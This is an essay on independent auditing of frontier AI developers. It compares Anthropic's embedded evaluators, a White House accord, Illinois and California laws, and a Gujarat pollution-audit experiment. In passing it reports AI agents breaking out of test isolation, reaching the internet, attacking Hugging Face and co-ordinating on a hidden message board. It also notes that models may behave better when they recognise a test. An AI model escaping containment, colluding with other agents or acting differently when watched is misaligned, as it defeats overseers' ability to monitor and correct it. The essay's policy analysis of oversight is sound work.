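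Anthropic has set up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this level of access for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate and attack its models, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

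Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

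### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control.

The first layer is the company's own technical and operational controls, which should monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any faults fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls. An independent board committee oversees all three layers and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator.

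The last two layers are the structural part of the accord. An outside auditor who reports to directors can bypass a manager who would rather not hear the findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee must also ensure that the company corrects the problems found. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so two companies could both comply even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might narrow that difference.

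The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the same four layers as commitments by the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Governments could later write its measures into law, and a company that has already appointed an auditor would have less reason to oppose such a law.

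### Illinois and California

Illinois had already passed a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028.

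The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor each year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The auditor checks whether they have complied with the framework and with related publication requirements.

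The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary, including documents that are redacted for the public, although the developer can insist that they read sensitive papers on its premises without taking notes. In their report, auditors must assess the company's internal controls and state whether senior staff have enough power to carry them out. Checking this would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a suspicious test continue.

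The auditor delivers the report to the developer but cannot order any changes. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Act also gives developers much freedom to set the standard they are audited against. A developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule would probably have allowed Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, and an auditor would then have checked the company against the weaker version.

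The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. That incentive could also have led certifying bodies to compete for developers' business by being lenient. The main safeguard against this was the attorney general's power to withdraw approval.

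The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. The agency would have published a list of enrolled auditors and taken complaints about misconduct. The bill did not require any developer to undergo an audit, so its effect would have depended on other laws requiring audits.

| Measure | Who appoints and pays the checker | What the checker may see | To whom it reports | Can it stop work? | Is it binding? |
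|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic chooses; evaluators must not depend on it financially | Nearly what its own risk staff see | The public, with limited redactions | No | No |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | OpenAI chooses; payment left open | Employee-like access | Left open | No such power promised | No |
| White House accord: outside auditor | The company chooses; payment left open | Enough to test the controls, with no detailed right of access | The board committee | No | No |
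| White House accord: board committee | The company designates directors | Internal and external reports | It is part of the board | It must see that faults are fixed; no specific power to halt | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires and pays | All reasonably necessary material | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | The attorney general approves certifiers; developers choose among them | Whatever certification requires | The attorney general and legislature receive reports | It could withdraw certification but not halt a model | Voluntary for developers |
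| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | No appointment; the state registers auditors | Depends on the law requiring the audit | Depends on the law requiring the audit | No | For auditors only |

### Auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat

The first column of the table is worrying given how environmental audits used to work in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Each year, certain factories there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report the figures to the state regulator.

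Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new arrangement, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of about a fifth of the sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if these checks showed that their figures were accurate.

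Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Suppose there are 100 such factories, of which 41 are within the limit, and the auditors pass 93. Even if all seven that fail are over the limit, so are 52 of those that pass. Learning that a factory had passed its audit would therefore raise a regulator's estimate of the chance that it is within the limit from 41 per cent to at most 44 per cent.

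Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If that reduction applied evenly to the 52 wrong passes, about ten would remain, and about four in five passes would be correct.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the factories assigned to them than about those that had hired them. This is close to an ideal substitution test, as Reason describes it, because the same people behaved differently under different structures. Training auditors or replacing dishonest ones would not have addressed the cause.

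The factories also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, compared with factories under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of heavy penalties from the regulator, including closure, if their emissions were reported accurately.

### What carries over to AI

Of the problems with auditing in Gujarat, the conflict of interest applies most directly to AI developers. A ban on paying auditors for a particular result, as in Illinois, does not remove it. Auditors in Gujarat had no such agreement with their clients but knew that an unhappy client could hire somebody else the next year, and auditors of AI developers will know this too. None of the measures adopted in 2026 stops developers from choosing their own auditors, pays auditors from a common fund or provides for a second team to repeat their checks.

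Legislators could add all three changes. Developers could pay into a state-run fund, which would choose an auditor at random from a list of qualified ones. A register like the one proposed in AB 1405 could supply the list. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show whether a state that adopted only one would get most of the benefit.

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had many factories and an environmental auditing trade, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models and few outsiders can evaluate those models. If only three organisations qualified, each would audit a given developer about every third year and would have some reason to stay on good terms with it. They would still be more independent than an auditor the developer could drop.

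Measurement is a greater obstacle. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no comparable number exists for whether a model is safe to train further, and two careful, competent evaluators may disagree. Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

Back-checks would therefore suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A second team could confirm that a test environment had no internet connection, that an alarm reached staff within the promised time, or that somebody had approved a restart before it happened, all of which were at issue in the break-ins. The second team could not settle a disagreement about the chance of catastrophe in the same way, and paying evaluators for agreeing with each other might discourage useful dissent.

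Finally, the factories responded because a regulator with real powers read the reports. The accord does not provide for such a regulator to read its reports. In Illinois, officials will receive the audits, but the findings will often concern a framework that the developer wrote. More truthful reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories', unless publicity, customers or insurers made up for some of the missing regulatory pressure.

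### Independence, access and capture

Even a fully independent outsider can learn little without access to the developer. METR's investigators had to work at OpenAI and read its records before they understood how its agents had co-operated. But access depends on the developer's goodwill unless a law guarantees it. People who share an office with those they check may also come to share their assumptions. Economists call it capture when a regulator ends up serving the interests of the industry it regulates.

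Anthropic tries to limit this risk by requiring evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. According to Clubic, the six METR employees also work separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These arrangements give them considerable independence in budget and reporting line. It is harder to make their careers independent, because AI developers are the most obvious future employers for people with their skills.

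The other evaluators vary in how independent they are. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since late 2025 and helps other companies use Claude, Anthropic's model. Its AI specialists may be excellent testers, but Accenture has more to lose from a damaging report than a non-profit without such a partnership. CNA reported a more general worry among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

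Amodei and Anthropic both cite the precedent of banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's explanation that resident examiners can detect risks before they affect the public. Bank examiners, though, work for a public authority, have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to be there. Embedding can still fail under those conditions. David Beim, a finance professor, found in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

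Beim's finding suggests that embedded evaluators should rotate, and that a separate team should sometimes review their conclusions. It doesn't show that evaluators should be kept out, because bank examiners without access would have known even less. Publishing assessments also helps, because other researchers can criticise any that are too soft.

### Six people and several layers

METR's team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important ones unread. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 test runs. If each of the six reviewed 50 runs a day and did nothing else, they would need 470 working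 days to review them all.

Evaluators can search records with software instead of reading everything, and they can check a sample. In Gujarat, checking about a fifth of the readings, as part of the wider reform, was enough to change how auditors behaved. Random checks deter concealment only if the evaluators choose them and the company cannot predict them. Employees can also point to problems, so METR's request for private interviews matters. Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, had known about the agents' message board for weeks.

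John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. He argued that a model that goes out of control is a risk to the developer's business. This risk gives the developer a reason to want honest evaluators. A polluting factory largely lacked that reason because its neighbours bore most of the harm. The reason is weaker if managers think a serious accident is unlikely or expect to lose more by falling behind a competitor.

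Developers may also object that outsiders duplicate work their own teams already do. OpenAI, for example, already has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. The accord calls for an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to examine the same controls, so staff may have to answer the same questions three times, which leaves them less time to fix problems.

Whether a second checker is worth paying for depends on how independently it works from the first. Suppose an internal team misses 30 per cent of serious faults and an outside team misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 15 per cent. But if the outside team works mainly from the internal team's summaries, it will tend to miss the same faults, and the share they miss together will be closer to 30 per cent.

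In one encouraging example, staff found Anthropic's fourth break-in only while gathering material for METR. An outside review requires someone to assemble evidence, and that work can expose a fault before the reviewers read anything.

More layers of oversight can still weaken responsibility, as the Columbia board found in NASA's launch reviews. The accord partly guards against this by making the board committee responsible for seeing that faults are fixed. Boeing's board had such a committee, but it did not prevent the door plug accident. An AI developer's committee would need to ask for evidence that each repair worked and have its own advisers to judge that evidence.

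### Annual audits of systems that change monthly

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents 55 days after those agents first reached the internet. An annual inspection on a random day would have had about a 15 per cent chance of falling within that period. By November OpenAI had changed its isolation, its monitoring and its approval rules, so an audit report from the spring would have been out of date.

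This argues strongly for embedded evaluators but less strongly against annual audits. Auditors can examine past records, and some of what the Illinois law requires them to examine, such as whether senior staff have enough authority, changes more slowly than a model does. An annual audit might have found that nobody at OpenAI had clear responsibility for an incident that crossed several teams, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to continue a training run already under way.

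Embedded evaluators and an outside auditor could support each other. The evaluators would follow daily work, which would make them harder to mislead. The auditor would be chosen by someone other than the company and visit once a year, and so would be less exposed to capture. On each visit, the auditor would check the company and ask whether the evaluators had received what they requested.

### Who could say no

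In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, and he cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example. Testers would then supply evidence to an agency that could act on it. The 737 MAX shows a risk of following the FAA's example, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

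Embedded evaluators have no comparable authority, and there is a reasonable case for withholding it. An evaluator who approves every training run shares responsibility for the result and may find it harder to criticise later. Managers who feared a veto might also tell the evaluators less. METR's freedom to publish gives it some influence, since Anthropic has publicly promised to listen to its evaluators and would have to explain itself if it ignored them.

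Publication is slow compared with a training run. If evaluators discovered that agents had reached the internet, a report published weeks later would be too late to contain them. In that case it would be better if evaluators could order a limited halt of, say, 72 hours, during which the board committee would have to decide whether work should resume. The company would still make the final decision, but at a level above the managers whose schedule was at stake. None of the accord's six signatories agreed to such a power when they signed it.

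*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed that legislation should include embedded evaluators, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. Anthropic could then no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, and its competitors would be bound by the same rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that matching Anthropic would be enough, because he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". A law that made every developer copy those practices would still have to specify who selects the evaluators and what happens when an evaluator wants to stop a run and the company does not.
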